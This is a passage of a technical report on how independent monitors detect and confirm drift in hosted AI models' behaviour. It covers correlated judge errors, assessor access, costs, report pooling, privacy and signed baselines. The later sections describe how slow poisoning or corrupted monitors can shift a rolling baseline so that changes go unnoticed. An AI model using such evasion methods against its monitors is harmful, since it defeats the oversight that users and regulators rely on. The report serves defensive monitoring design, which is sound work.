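AI makes it easy to give every monitor different software, but the programs can still share faults. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many agents had calculated the wrong kind of circle around three points, and programs by different agents often failed on exactly the same inputs.

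Single programs failed 387 times on average, and majority voting in groups of three reduced this to 131. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence for the method, but one very poor program accounts for more than half of the 387. Without it, the average would have been about 173. Voting removed the errors that only that program made, but left most of the errors that programs shared.

Using different models helps more than giving one model different instructions. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested programs by twelve models on 224 problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Groups of five programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% when all five came from one model. Varying the prompt made almost no difference. The failures also overlapped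 more on unusual inputs than on ordinary ones, which is a bad sign for monitors because a judge is most likely to go wrong on unusual replies.

Models that answer questions also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Some wrong answers are probably more plausible than others, which would explain part of the overlap, but shared errors affect a vote in the same way whatever their cause.

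Errors overlapped more between models from the same company and between more accurate models. A group that chooses the most accurate models as judges may therefore get less independence. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

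Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined what such overlap does to a judge. They measured the similarity of two models as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. The measure is 0 for models that agree no more than their accuracy implies. Nine judges then marked the written answers of 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct solutions. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' true accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Llama model was right more often, by 51% to 41%.

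In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These are correlations, and the researchers note that proving a causal effect would require making a model less similar without making it less capable. Still, using a judge closely related to the monitored model is risky, because the judge may accept the errors a monitor needs to notice.

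Neither study measured how often judges mislabel the same refusals, and labelling refusals is easier than marking exam answers. Their percentages are not values of r, so they cannot go directly into the formula for the effective number. The formula can still show how much using different judges might help, because it also holds when r is the average correlation over all pairs of monitors. Suppose that monitors with the same judge have a correlation of 0.5. If all 25 use one judge, the group is equivalent to about two independent monitors. If they are divided evenly among five judges whose errors are unrelated, it is equivalent to about eight. With the same five judges but a correlation of 0.1 between monitors that use different ones, it is equivalent to five.

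### Funding, access and publication rights

Monitors that run different software can still depend on one institution. A provider that pays them, grants their access or approves their reports can influence all of them at once, even if every monitor is honest.

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each began admitting outside assessors to their offices. The assessors study a company's internal tests, training and risks. Unlike a network of drift monitors, they do not hold copies of one baseline or probe a live model in rounds, but these arrangements are examples of the terms on which AI companies accept outside scrutiny.

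Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Under Anthropic's criteria, an independent evaluator cannot own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings from its reports.

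METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers at least know that they cannot check much of the reasoning.

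OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week pilot. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may report which requests OpenAI declined.

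Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of the work as essential to the agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

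SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the assessor METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These ties do not show that any particular finding is wrong. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a company that can withdraw access can end the scrutiny, however careful the assessor is.

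METR also assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any blind spot in its methods could affect both assessments. Two reports from one organisation are weaker confirmation than two from organisations with separate staff and methods.

Drift monitors that use an ordinary paid account need less from the provider than embedded assessors do, and they can publish their counts without revealing anything about its internal systems. But they depend on the provider's terms of service, which often restrict benchmarking, and a provider that enforced those terms could silence many monitors at once. The group should record a monitor that has lost access, or cannot publish, as missing. If it counted these monitors as "no change", the provider could lower the number of alarms by closing accounts.

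### Varied probes and comparable reports

The simplest way to reduce shared blind spots is to give monitors different probes. Suppose a model's refusal rate rises from 10% to 15% on one of five topics and stays the same on the other four. If all 25 monitors ask about one topic chosen at random, they have a four-in-five chance of choosing an unaffected topic and missing the change, however many probes they send. If five monitors cover each topic instead, the affected topic receives 1,000 probes. The group can test each topic separately and raise the alarm when any topic reaches 129 refusals, which keeps the overall false alarm rate at about 1% and detects the change about 97% of the time.

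That protection is weaker for small changes. If the rate on the one topic rises only to 12%, the five monitors detect it in about 20% of rounds. The group would need several rounds to be reasonably sure of detecting the change, but it would not permanently miss changes on four of the topics.

Different probes also make reports harder to combine. Twenty refusals out of 200 may be normal for questions about household chemicals and alarming for questions about cooking, so the group cannot add up the counts and compare the total with 500. Each monitor first has to express its result as a number of standard deviations above or below its own baseline. The group needs an accurate baseline for every set of probes, and covering five topics takes five times as many baseline probes as covering one with the same precision. When two monitors disagree, they also have to work out whether the model treated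 them differently or the disagreement comes from their different questions.

The same trade-off applies to judges and software. Five monitors that each use a different judge are less likely to share a mistake, but they may report different refusal rates even for identical replies. If every monitor's judge labels the same sample of stored replies, the group can measure these differences and adjust for them.

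As a compromise, each monitor can divide its probes between a common set and a set of its own. With 100 common probes each, the 25 monitors can still pool 2,500 directly comparable results, enough to detect the original rise from 10% to 12% about 81% of the time if the errors are independent. Each monitor's other 100 probes can cover topics that the common set leaves out. Keeping these probes private also makes it harder for a provider to recognise every probe and answer it with the original model.

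## What does coordination cost?

Simple probes cost a group of monitors almost nothing. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues estimate that hourly monitoring with B3IT costs $0.52 per endpoint per year, so 25 monitors would cost about $13 a year in total, plus 11 cents to set up all their border inputs. For such a group, the main drawbacks are delay, the disclosure of private information, and the time people spend investigating alarms.

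### When probes are expensive

B3IT is cheap because each probe uses a very short prompt and needs only one output token. A refusal test needs longer answers. Suppose each probe uses 50 input tokens and 200 output tokens, at the average prices in the B3IT study ($0.38 and $1.20 per million tokens). The 5,000 probes in the running example would cost about $1.30 a round, or about $470 a year for daily rounds and $11,000 for hourly ones.

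Probes that set an AI agent a long task cost far more. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of such tasks, each attempt took an average of 94 minutes and 262 model calls and cost an estimated $48.40, so 5,000 such probes would cost $242,000. The cost also varies widely by model. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on AI research tasks and found mean costs per task from $3.90 for LongCat-2.0 to $89.90 for Claude Opus 4.7. Failed attempts can cost more than successful ones. On the terminal benchmark, attempts by GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $664 on a task it never solved and $101 on one it did, so a drift that makes a model less capable may also make it more expensive to test.

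Even a standard set of tests is too expensive to repeat every hour. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight benchmarks at about $800.

Coordination saves the most money when the tasks used as probes are expensive. Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 50% to 40%. A test with a 1% false alarm rate needs about 320 tasks to detect the fall nine times out of ten. Running them all would cost one monitor $15,500. If 25 monitors divide the tasks and pool the results, each runs about 13 and pays $620.

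### A collector, a bulletin board or gossip

In the simplest arrangement, each monitor sends its counts to a central collector, which compares the total with the threshold and sends back a verdict. In the running example, the group's power falls only from 98.5% to about 98% if one monitor fails, but the group gets no verdict if the collector fails. Biswas and colleagues also warn that anyone who compromises the collector can dictate the result.

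Each monitor signs its counts and posts them to a public bulletin board by a deadline. Every monitor then downloads all the posts and computes the verdict itself. The board's operator cannot alter a signed post or announce a false total, but can leave posts out or show different versions of the board to different readers, as a dishonest certificate log could. If the board goes offline, the monitors can repost their results elsewhere after some delay. A corrupted monitor could also wait to see the honest counts before posting its own. To prevent this, monitors can first post a hash of their counts combined with a secret random number, then reveal both after the deadline, which doubles the number of posts.

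Gossip needs no central point. Each monitor keeps a table of every monitor's latest signed report and sends it to its neighbours, which copy any entry newer than their own. Losing one monitor does little harm unless it was the only link between two parts of the group. Each part would then have to decide alone, and a part with half of the probes would detect the drift only about 80% of the time.

The table compares the traffic for 25 monitors. A step is the time one message takes.

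| Arrangement | Messages per round | Reports carried | Steps until every monitor can have the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central collector | 50 | 25, plus 25 verdicts | 2 |
| Bulletin board | 50 | 650 | 2 |
| Gossip in a ring, two neighbours each | 50 | 1,250 | 12 |
| Gossip, four neighbours each | 100 | 2,500 | At least 3 |
| Every monitor sends its own report to all others | 600 | 600 | 1 |

This traffic uses little bandwidth. If a signed report takes 200 bytes, 2,500 of them come to half a megabyte. Delay can be a bigger problem. In AUDITOPUS, reports move one step per round of probing, so in a ring of monitors that probe once a day, the last report would arrive after 12 days. The monitors can avoid this by exchanging messages more often than they probe. *Distributed Bayesian Quickest Change Detection in Sensor Networks* (2015) describes such a design, with several exchanges between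 neighbours for each new observation. If each step takes a second, the last report would arrive after 12 seconds.

Neighbours can also exchange a single number instead of a table. In the method that Liu, Zhang and Xie (2017) propose in *Distributed Change Detection via Average Consensus over Networks*, each sensor keeps its own CUSUM score and a second, shared score. At every step, it updates the shared score to

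weighted average of (shared score + latest change in own CUSUM),

taken over itself and its neighbours. Any sensor whose shared score reaches the threshold raises the alarm.

The averaging spreads evidence through the network without changing the total. Suppose four sensors stand in a line, and the first has a score of 8 while the others have 0. With the weights used in the paper, the shared scores become 5, 3, 0 and 0 after one step, and 4.25, 3.375, 0.375 and 0 after two. If no new evidence arrives, all four scores approach 2.

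Liu, Zhang and Xie compared this gossip method with a central collector using Sum-CUSUM and with a *one-shot* scheme, in which sensors send nothing before their own alarm. The one-shot scheme is the first-alarm rule from *One shot schemes for decentralized quickest change detection* (2008). When a change reached all four sensors at once, the collector was fastest and the one-shot scheme was slowest. The collector was also fastest when the change reached the other three sensors after short random delays, averaging 20 observations. When those delays averaged 200 observations, the one-shot scheme was fastest, because the other sensors' evidence came too late to help. Gossip was fastest when the change reached a second sensor soon after the first and the other two much later. Four sensors are too few to show how large these differences would be for 25 monitors, but the results suggest that gossip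 could suit a model update that a provider releases region by region, if monitors in the same region are neighbours.

### Reporting only high scores

Monitors can save traffic by reporting only when their CUSUM score is high. Liu, Zhang and Mei (2016), in *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams*, studied this rule for sensors with little energy and bandwidth to spare. A sensor sends its score only if it is at least b. On an unchanged model, the probability of this is at most e^(−b), so to keep the average share of sensors reporting below η, the group sets

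b = log(1/η).

For η = 10%, b is 2.3. Without drift, an average of at most 2.5 monitors in a group of 25 would then report each round. After a drift, more scores rise above b, so traffic increases.

When a score is missing, the collector can count it as zero and add up the scores it receives, or it can add up only the amounts by which the received scores exceed b. The table gives the second method's average delays, in observations, from simulations that used Xie and Siegmund's set-up with 100 sensors. The delays in the first row are about one observation shorter than Xie and Siegmund's for the same rule, probably because the two papers count the first observation differently.

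| Sensors reporting when nothing has changed | 1 affected | 3 affected | 10 affected | 30 affected | 100 affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (Sum-CUSUM) | 52.1 | 21.8 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| At most 61% | 48.2 | 20.2 | 8.2 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| At most 10% | 33.9 | 15.4 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| At most 1% | 25.2 | 13.8 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 4.4 |

Sending fewer reports made detection faster when the change affected ten sensors or fewer, because leaving out the small scores of unaffected sensors lets the collector use a lower threshold. When the change affected every sensor, the low scores contained useful evidence, and reducing reports to 1% more than doubled the delay. Since messages between AI monitors use so few resources, the main reason to send fewer reports is to filter out noise when a change reaches only a few monitors.

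Silence can also mean that a monitor has crashed or lost its account, so monitors need to send an occasional message to show that they are still running. These messages use up part of the saving. In *Quickest Change Detection in Adaptive Censoring Sensor Networks* (2015), the collector also sends the sensors instructions about when to report, which adds more messages.

*Data-Efficient Quickest Outlying Sequence Detection in Sensor Networks* (2014) describes a method in which sensors skip observations as well as messages. A sensor stops observing for a while when its score falls below zero, and reports only when its score is high. For monitors that use agent tasks as probes, skipping a probe saves far more than skipping a message, but a paused monitor cannot detect a change until it resumes.

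### Sharing answers or planning queries together

A group of monitors can also coordinate the questions it asks. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues, 2024) studies up to five agents auditing the same model, each for a different kind of discrimination. One agent might compare decisions for men and women, and another those for married and unmarried people. Each agent has a fixed number of queries to estimate the gap between its two groups' rates of positive decisions.

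The agents can work alone, share their answers afterwards, or both plan their queries together and share their answers. The researchers combined each of these options with three ways of choosing queries. *Uniform sampling* picks people at random. *Stratified sampling* gives every group the same number of queries. *Neyman sampling* gives more queries to groups that are larger or have more varied outcomes. It is the most accurate method, but it requires information that an auditor would not have in advance.

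They ran the audits on three datasets, repeating each experiment 300 times:

- Folktables has 5.9 million records and concerns whether people on low incomes have public health insurance.
- German Credit has 1,000 records and concerns whether loan applicants are good credit risks.
- ProPublica has 6,172 records and concerns whether people accused of a crime reoffend within two years.

The recorded outcomes took the place of a model's answers, so the experiments did not involve a live model.

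With two agents and stratified sampling, collaboration reduced the average error by 17.4% to 24.6%, and planning beforehand worked about as well as sharing afterwards. Sharing helps because several audits can use the same record. For example, an agent studying gender can use the answer for a person whom the other agent selected for their marital status. Doubling the number of answers in every group would reduce the error by 29%, so the agents got most of the possible benefit.

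When agents shared answers afterwards, the error kept falling as the number of agents rose to five. The advantage of stratified over uniform sampling also shrank, because most of an agent's data came from other agents, which had selected people without regard to its groups. On Folktables, the two methods performed similarly with five agents.

With stratified sampling, by contrast, planning reduced the error at first, but with five agents the error either barely improved or became worse, most clearly on Folktables. This happens because stratified sampling divides the queries equally among all combinations of the attributes. Five attributes with two groups each give 32 combinations, such as young, married, foreign-born women who have recently moved. With 500 queries per agent, as in the Folktables experiment, each combination receives about 78 of the 2,500 queries, whether it covers a sixth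 of the population or almost nobody. The largest combinations affect the overall estimate most, but they receive too few queries to measure accurately.

A simplified calculation shows the size of the loss. Suppose the attributes are independent, outcomes vary equally in every combination, and the agents want to estimate an overall rate. Compared with uniform sampling, equal division multiplies the variance by

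2 × (p² + (1 − p)²)

for each attribute, where p is the share of people in one of its two groups. The factor is 1 for an even split and rises as the split becomes more uneven. With the proportions in Folktables, the factors for gender and marital status multiply to 1.09, so two agents' 1,000 planned queries are worth about 920 random ones. For all five attributes, the product is 2.5, and 2,500 planned queries are worth only about 990. The three extra agents therefore add almost nothing.

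de Vos and colleagues prove that the variance eventually grows without limit as more agents join, provided that the largest combination does not shrink too quickly. This condition held for every choice of attributes they checked in the three datasets. The problem is the equal division and not planning itself. Planned uniform sampling gives the same result as sharing afterwards, and planned Neyman sampling performed best, although auditors could not use it in practice.

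Although the experiments assume honest agents working for one auditor and measure fairness at a single time, the same reasoning applies to drift monitors. Dividing probes equally among five topics suits a group that tests each topic separately. To estimate the refusal rate over all traffic, the group should instead divide them in proportion to how often users ask about each topic.

### Keeping probes and records private

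Sharing answers in full also means sharing the questions. A hospital's probes may contain patient records that it cannot legally pass on. De Vos and colleagues note that legal procedures often limit cooperation between public agencies as well. Even probes that contain no sensitive data stop being useful if they become public and the provider learns to recognise them.

The simplest remedy is to share only counts, as AUDITOPUS does. This adds almost no overhead and loses no information about the total, but other monitors cannot check the counts or relabel the replies with a different judge. Counts can also reveal something about individuals. If everyone knows the outcome of all but one of a hospital's probes, the hospital's refusal count reveals the remaining outcome.

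A monitor can limit this leak by adding random noise to its count before sending it. *Differential privacy* measures the protection with a parameter ε. Changing one record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. For a refusal count, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε.

In the running example, ε = 1 adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 refusals to each monitor's count, and the group's power falls only from 98.5% to about 98%. With ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 14 refusals, more than three times the ordinary chance variation, and power falls to about 16%. If the monitors reuse the same records, the privacy loss accumulates, so ten rounds at ε = 0.1 give only as much protection as one round at ε = 1.

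*Secure computation* gives the group the total without revealing any monitor's count. For example, each pair of monitors can share a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts. Each masked count looks random, but the secret numbers cancel in the total. With 25 monitors, this requires 300 secret numbers, and if one monitor drops out before reporting, the others have to work together to remove its secret numbers from the total.

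The two remedies can work together. *SoK* (2026), a survey of private methods for training models jointly, describes how a group can generate the noise inside the secure computation, without a trusted party. The group then adds noise once to the total, instead of to each of the 25 counts. At ε = 0.1, this would raise the power in the running example from about 16% to about 93%. According to the survey, cryptographic methods need a lot of communication or computing, and generating the noise securely adds to this. Adding up 25 counts is a much smaller task than training a model, so the communication and computing needed here should be modest.

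The more serious drawback of secure addition is that it hides the differences between monitors. If a change reaches three of the 25, the group cannot detect that three counts are unusual or compare a suspect monitor's reports with that monitor's earlier ones. Biswas and colleagues suggest also running these checks inside the secure computation, which would make it more complex and resource-intensive.

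None of these methods hides the probes from the provider, which has to read a question to answer it. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes using *private information retrieval*, a technique for fetching an item from a database without revealing which one. The auditor hides its real queries in a larger set, and the provider cannot tell which answers the auditor retrieves. The provider has to prepare answers for the whole set and take part in the protocol. A regulator might be able to require this, but a monitor with an ordinary customer account could not.

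### False alarms and the work of investigating them

If 25 monitors test one unchanged endpoint every hour and alert people separately, a false alarm rate of 1% per test will produce about 2,190 false alarms a year. Investigating each one for two hours would take more than two full-time staff, while the group may be spending only $13 a year on probes. If the monitors tested daily instead, at least one would still raise a false alarm on about 81 days a year.

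Raising every monitor's threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. If any of the 25 CUSUM monitors can alert people, and the group must average 1,000 rounds between false alarms, each monitor has to average about 25,000. Each monitor's threshold then rises from log(1,000) to log(25,000), and its typical delay rises from 16 rounds to 24.

A confirmation step often takes fewer resources. Suppose the group pools its counts, repeats the test with new probes whenever the total reaches 551, and alerts people only if the second total also reaches 551. With hourly rounds, false alarms fall from about 79 a year to fewer than one. However, alerts come one round later, the group uses about 1% more probes while the model is unchanged, and power falls from 98.5% to 97%. Repeating a weak test would be much less useful, because a monitor that detects the drift 8% of the time would do so twice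 in a row only 0.6% of the time.

The repeated test also has to avoid the errors of the first. If an updated judge caused the alarm by mislabelling ordinary answers, it will probably mislabel them again. The group can use a different judge to label the new replies and can send some of the new probes through another network route.

Some confirmation rules take longer. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues required four days of altered answers, which excludes brief disturbances but would also have excluded the faulty update that affected Grok for 16 hours in July 2025. A group can instead wait for a second monitor to raise its own alarm, a rule that Fellouris and colleagues analyse. This prevents one faulty monitor from triggering the group's alarm alone, but the group may wait a very long time if a change reaches only one monitor.

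Even a correct alarm can take a long time to explain. Anthropic spent about a month tracing the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 to three causes. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the symptoms varied with when people used the product and which features they used, because each change affected different traffic on its own schedule. Outside monitors usually cannot inspect the provider's code and records, as Anthropic could, so they may be able to show when and where the behaviour changed but still depend on the provider to find out why.

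## What keeps the copies of the baseline correct?

An authorised change to the model makes every copy of the baseline out of date at once. Until the monitors replace their copies, they test the new model against the old one's expected behaviour. If some monitors switch earlier than others, their results will conflict even though the model is working as its operator intended.

Suppose the operator announces a release that raises the refusal rate from 10% to 12% because of a new safety rule. If all 25 monitors keep the old copy, the pooled test raises a false alarm in 98.5% of rounds. If 12 of them have switched to the new one, their combined baseline predicts 548 refusals but the monitors record about 600, so the test raises a false alarm in about half the rounds.

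An old copy can also hide drift. If an authorised release lowers the refusal rate to 8% and an unannounced change later brings it back to 10%, monitors with the old copy will miss the change because the rate matches their baseline. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for companies that run AI agents, warns of both problems. It recommends suspending the agent, discarding the stored reference and recent data, building a new reference, and returning the agent to service only after it passes validation. Outside monitors cannot suspend a provider's model, so they have to replace their baseline while the model is in use.

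When monitors disagree, comparing their raw counts can help explain why. If 13 report drift and 12 report none, but all 25 recorded similar numbers of refusals, they probably observed the same model and their copies of the baseline differ. Each monitor can attach the hash of its baseline to every report to make this easy to check.

### One update, step by step

An orderly update could work like this:

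1. **Announcement.** The operator publishes a signed notice that names the new version, the products it affects, the start date and the expected changes in behaviour.
2. **Fresh sampling.** Each of the 25 monitors sends 2,000 probes to the new model. At the prices used earlier, the 50,000 probes cost about $13.
3. **Comparison.** The monitors compare their new samples with each other and with the old baseline.
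4. **Signing.** Monitors that accept the result sign the new file, which becomes valid once enough of them have done so.
5. **Switch-over.** All the monitors start using the new file in the same round. If the operator releases the model region by region, they can compare the same probes with both copies until the release is complete.
6. **Retention.** Every monitor keeps the old file.

The first step often fails in practice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that users of a hosted model, unlike users of ordinary software libraries, often cannot choose when to adopt a new version. If a change is unannounced, the group should treat it as drift, even if it later turns out to be harmless.

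The large sample in the second step limits the error that every copy will share. If the new refusal rate is 12%, a baseline of 50,000 probes lets the pooled test detect a further rise of two points about 96% of the time, compared with 97% if the group knew the new rate exactly. The monitors also need to confirm that they all sampled the new model. If five monitors in one region were still reaching the old one, together they would record about 1,000 refusals instead of 1,200, a gap of six standard deviations.

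Comparing the new sample with the old baseline matters because whatever the model does during sampling becomes the new standard. An operator could announce a faster model without mentioning that it also refuses more questions. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of requests and a fresh one. It measures the share of requests whose type of outcome changes, for example from an answer to a refusal. Someone should inspect those requests, although a change is not necessarily a fault.

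Random answers complicate this measure. If a model refuses each request with 10% probability, two runs of it will differ on 18% of requests (2 × 0.10 × 0.90). A run with 10% refusal probability and one with 12% will differ on 19.6%. The group therefore has to compare how often the old and new versions disagree with how often two runs of the old version disagree. The measure also misses changes in the content of answers when the type of outcome stays the same, so *RADE* combines it with separate scoring of correctness.

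The group can use the retained files to return to an earlier baseline if the operator withdraws a release, and to measure how much the model has changed over many updates. For example, five authorised releases that each add one percentage point to the refusal rate might each seem minor, but together they raise it from 10% to 15%.

### What hashes, signatures and logs can prove

Monitors can check that they hold the same file by comparing the hashes of their copies. A digital signature on the file shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved it.

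If one key is enough to approve a baseline, anyone who steals it can approve a false one. The Update Framework, a specification for securing software updates, addresses this with *threshold signatures*, which make a file valid only if a minimum number of keyholders have signed it. If a group of 25 monitors requires 17 signatures, an attacker needs 17 keys to forge an update. Any two sets of 17 signers share at least nine members, so two conflicting versions can both become valid only if at least nine monitors sign both. But nine monitors can block an update by refusing to sign.

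Several other rules in the framework would be useful for baselines:

- Version numbers cannot go down, which prevents an attacker from passing off an old file as current. To return to an earlier baseline, the group would issue it again under a new number.
- Files expire. An attacker who blocks updates can keep a monitor on an old file only until its expiry date, when the monitor will notice the problem.
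- A signed list specifies which files belong together, so a monitor cannot combine the questions from one version with the expected frequencies from another.
- A new list of keyholders needs enough signatures from both the old list and the new one. The group can therefore change its membership without asking everyone to trust the new members from scratch.

Sigstore, which provides tools for signing software, uses this system for its own keys. According to Sigstore's key list (2025), three of five named people had to sign any change to the main list of trusted keys. The period for renewing that list began 46 days before it expired. The software that checks signatures can also have faults. Docker's *CVE-2026-23992* describes a flaw in one implementation, which accepted a threshold of zero signatures and so switched off signature checking.

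If the group records the baseline's hash in a public append-only log, like those used in Certificate Transparency, the dated entry prevents anyone from later writing a different baseline to fit the results and claiming that it came first. Sigstore runs such a log, Rekor, for software signatures. Google (2025) notes that anyone can search the public log for signatures on malicious files.

AI companies already use some of these methods for models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists the hash of every file in a release and covers the list with one signature. The list can include datasets, so a developer could sign a baseline together with the model it describes. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. Signature checking is less advanced. According to *Cold-Start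 Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), operators still have to set up checks by hand when they download models to serve.

A signature also protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) demonstrates an attack through the templates and settings that accompany a model, which developers often leave unsigned. Signing the complete release and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack. One signature should likewise cover the whole baseline, including its system prompt, temperature and judge, because a change to any of them can alter the measured refusal rate.

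A monitor can't determine from any of this which model is behind an endpoint. Sharif observes in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that Sigstore signs stored model files but not the models' answers, and that no production system links each answer to a specific model version.

Cryptography cannot prove that the baseline describes good behaviour either. The Update Framework checks files without interpreting their contents, so a baseline recorded from a biased or faulty model can have 25 valid signatures. Similarly, Google says that model signing protects users only if the systems that trained the model were not already compromised.

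### How small steps can mislead a monitor that keeps learning

A group could avoid formal updates by using a *rolling* baseline, which its monitors continually recalculate from recent results. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues use a *fixed* baseline, comparing new answers with a sample taken at the start. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used a rolling one, judging each day's change in log probabilities against a running average of recent changes. Their method adapts to each endpoint's usual variation, but it might miss a change spread over many weeks if no single day's change is unusual.

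Research on computer networks shows how an attacker can exploit relearning. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a detector for denial-of-service attacks, which flood part of a network with traffic. The detector learned the network's main traffic patterns and raised an alarm when new traffic did not fit them. The attacker added junk traffic along the route of a planned attack so that the detector would learn to treat large swings in traffic on that route as normal.

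*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reports simulated attacks on all 144 routes of Abilene, a research network in the United States, in every five-minute period of a week. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the attacks. After a week of poisoning with junk traffic that raised the average load on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%, even though the attacker could observe only the link where the junk traffic entered the network.

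Spreading the junk traffic over several weeks worked better. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) calls this the "Boiling Frog" method. The detector relearned normal traffic every week from the previous week's data, after discarding anything it had flagged. But each week's junk traffic was only slightly heavier than the last, so most of it passed the filter and became part of the new baseline. When traffic on the affected links grew by 5% a week, the detector was missing 50% of attacks after three weeks. To achieve that in a single week, the attacker would have had to raise traffic by about 18%.

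The defence, also called ANTIDOTE, replaces the detector's statistics with versions that outliers affect less. When the poisoning lasted one week, it missed about half as many attacks as the original detector. When the junk traffic grew by 2% a week, ANTIDOTE still missed fewer than 20% of attacks after ten weeks, while the original missed more than 50%. Faster growth eventually helped ANTIDOTE, because it began to reject more of the junk. The tests over several weeks used simulated traffic because the real traffic changed so much from week to week that the original detector often performed poorly even without an attacker. Real drift monitors may also struggle to tell poisoning from ordinary change.

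Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how quickly an attacker can move a simpler detector. It averages its stored readings to find a centre and raises an alarm for any reading more than a fixed distance, the radius, from that centre. The attacker's best method is to submit readings just inside the boundary, always on the same side. If the detector stores n readings and replaces old ones as new ones arrive, i such readings move the centre by

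i / n

radii. If it keeps every reading it has ever accepted, the centre moves by at most

ln(1 + i/n)

radii. With n = 1,000, moving the centre by three radii takes 3,000 readings in the first case and at least 19,000 in the second. A detector that never forgets is therefore much harder to mislead, but it is also slow to adapt to legitimate changes.

These formulas assume that the attacker supplies all the new readings. If the attacker supplies only a share v, the honest readings keep pulling the centre back, and the average movement never exceeds

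v / (1 − v)

radii, however long the attack lasts. Kloft and Laskov tested this with web requests recorded at a German research institute and 20 kinds of attack. They calculated that an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. For the attack that needed 15.2%, a simulation succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%.

The limit holds only while the detector keeps accepting honest readings. If the centre moves far enough, the detector starts rejecting them, and the attacker's share of the accepted readings grows. Kloft and Laskov therefore recommend watching the false alarm rate. If it exceeds a set level (0.5% in their experiments), the detector should stop learning and reload an earlier safe state. A group of monitors could reload one of the baselines retained from past updates.

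Corrupted monitors that feed false results into a shared rolling baseline are like the attacker who controls a limited share of the readings. If three of 25 monitors supply false readings, v is 12% and the centre moves by at most 0.14 radii. A provider that slowly alters its own model can move the centre further, because every honest probe then returns altered answers and no unaltered readings remain to pull the centre back. The false alarm rate need not rise while this happens.

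### Why a fixed baseline detects slow drift

Suppose the refusal rate starts at 10% and rises by 0.02 percentage points per round, reaching 12% after 100 rounds. One group compares its pooled count with the original rate. Another compares its own with the average of the previous ten rounds.

If the rate rises by s per round, after t rounds it is s × t above the fixed baseline. A rolling average over w rounds lags behind by only

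s × (w + 1) / 2,

however long the drift continues. With w = 10, this is 0.11 percentage points, or 5.5 refusals in 5,000 probes.

| Round | Actual refusal rate | Expected excess over fixed baseline | Chance of an alarm, fixed | Expected excess over rolling baseline | Chance of an alarm, rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
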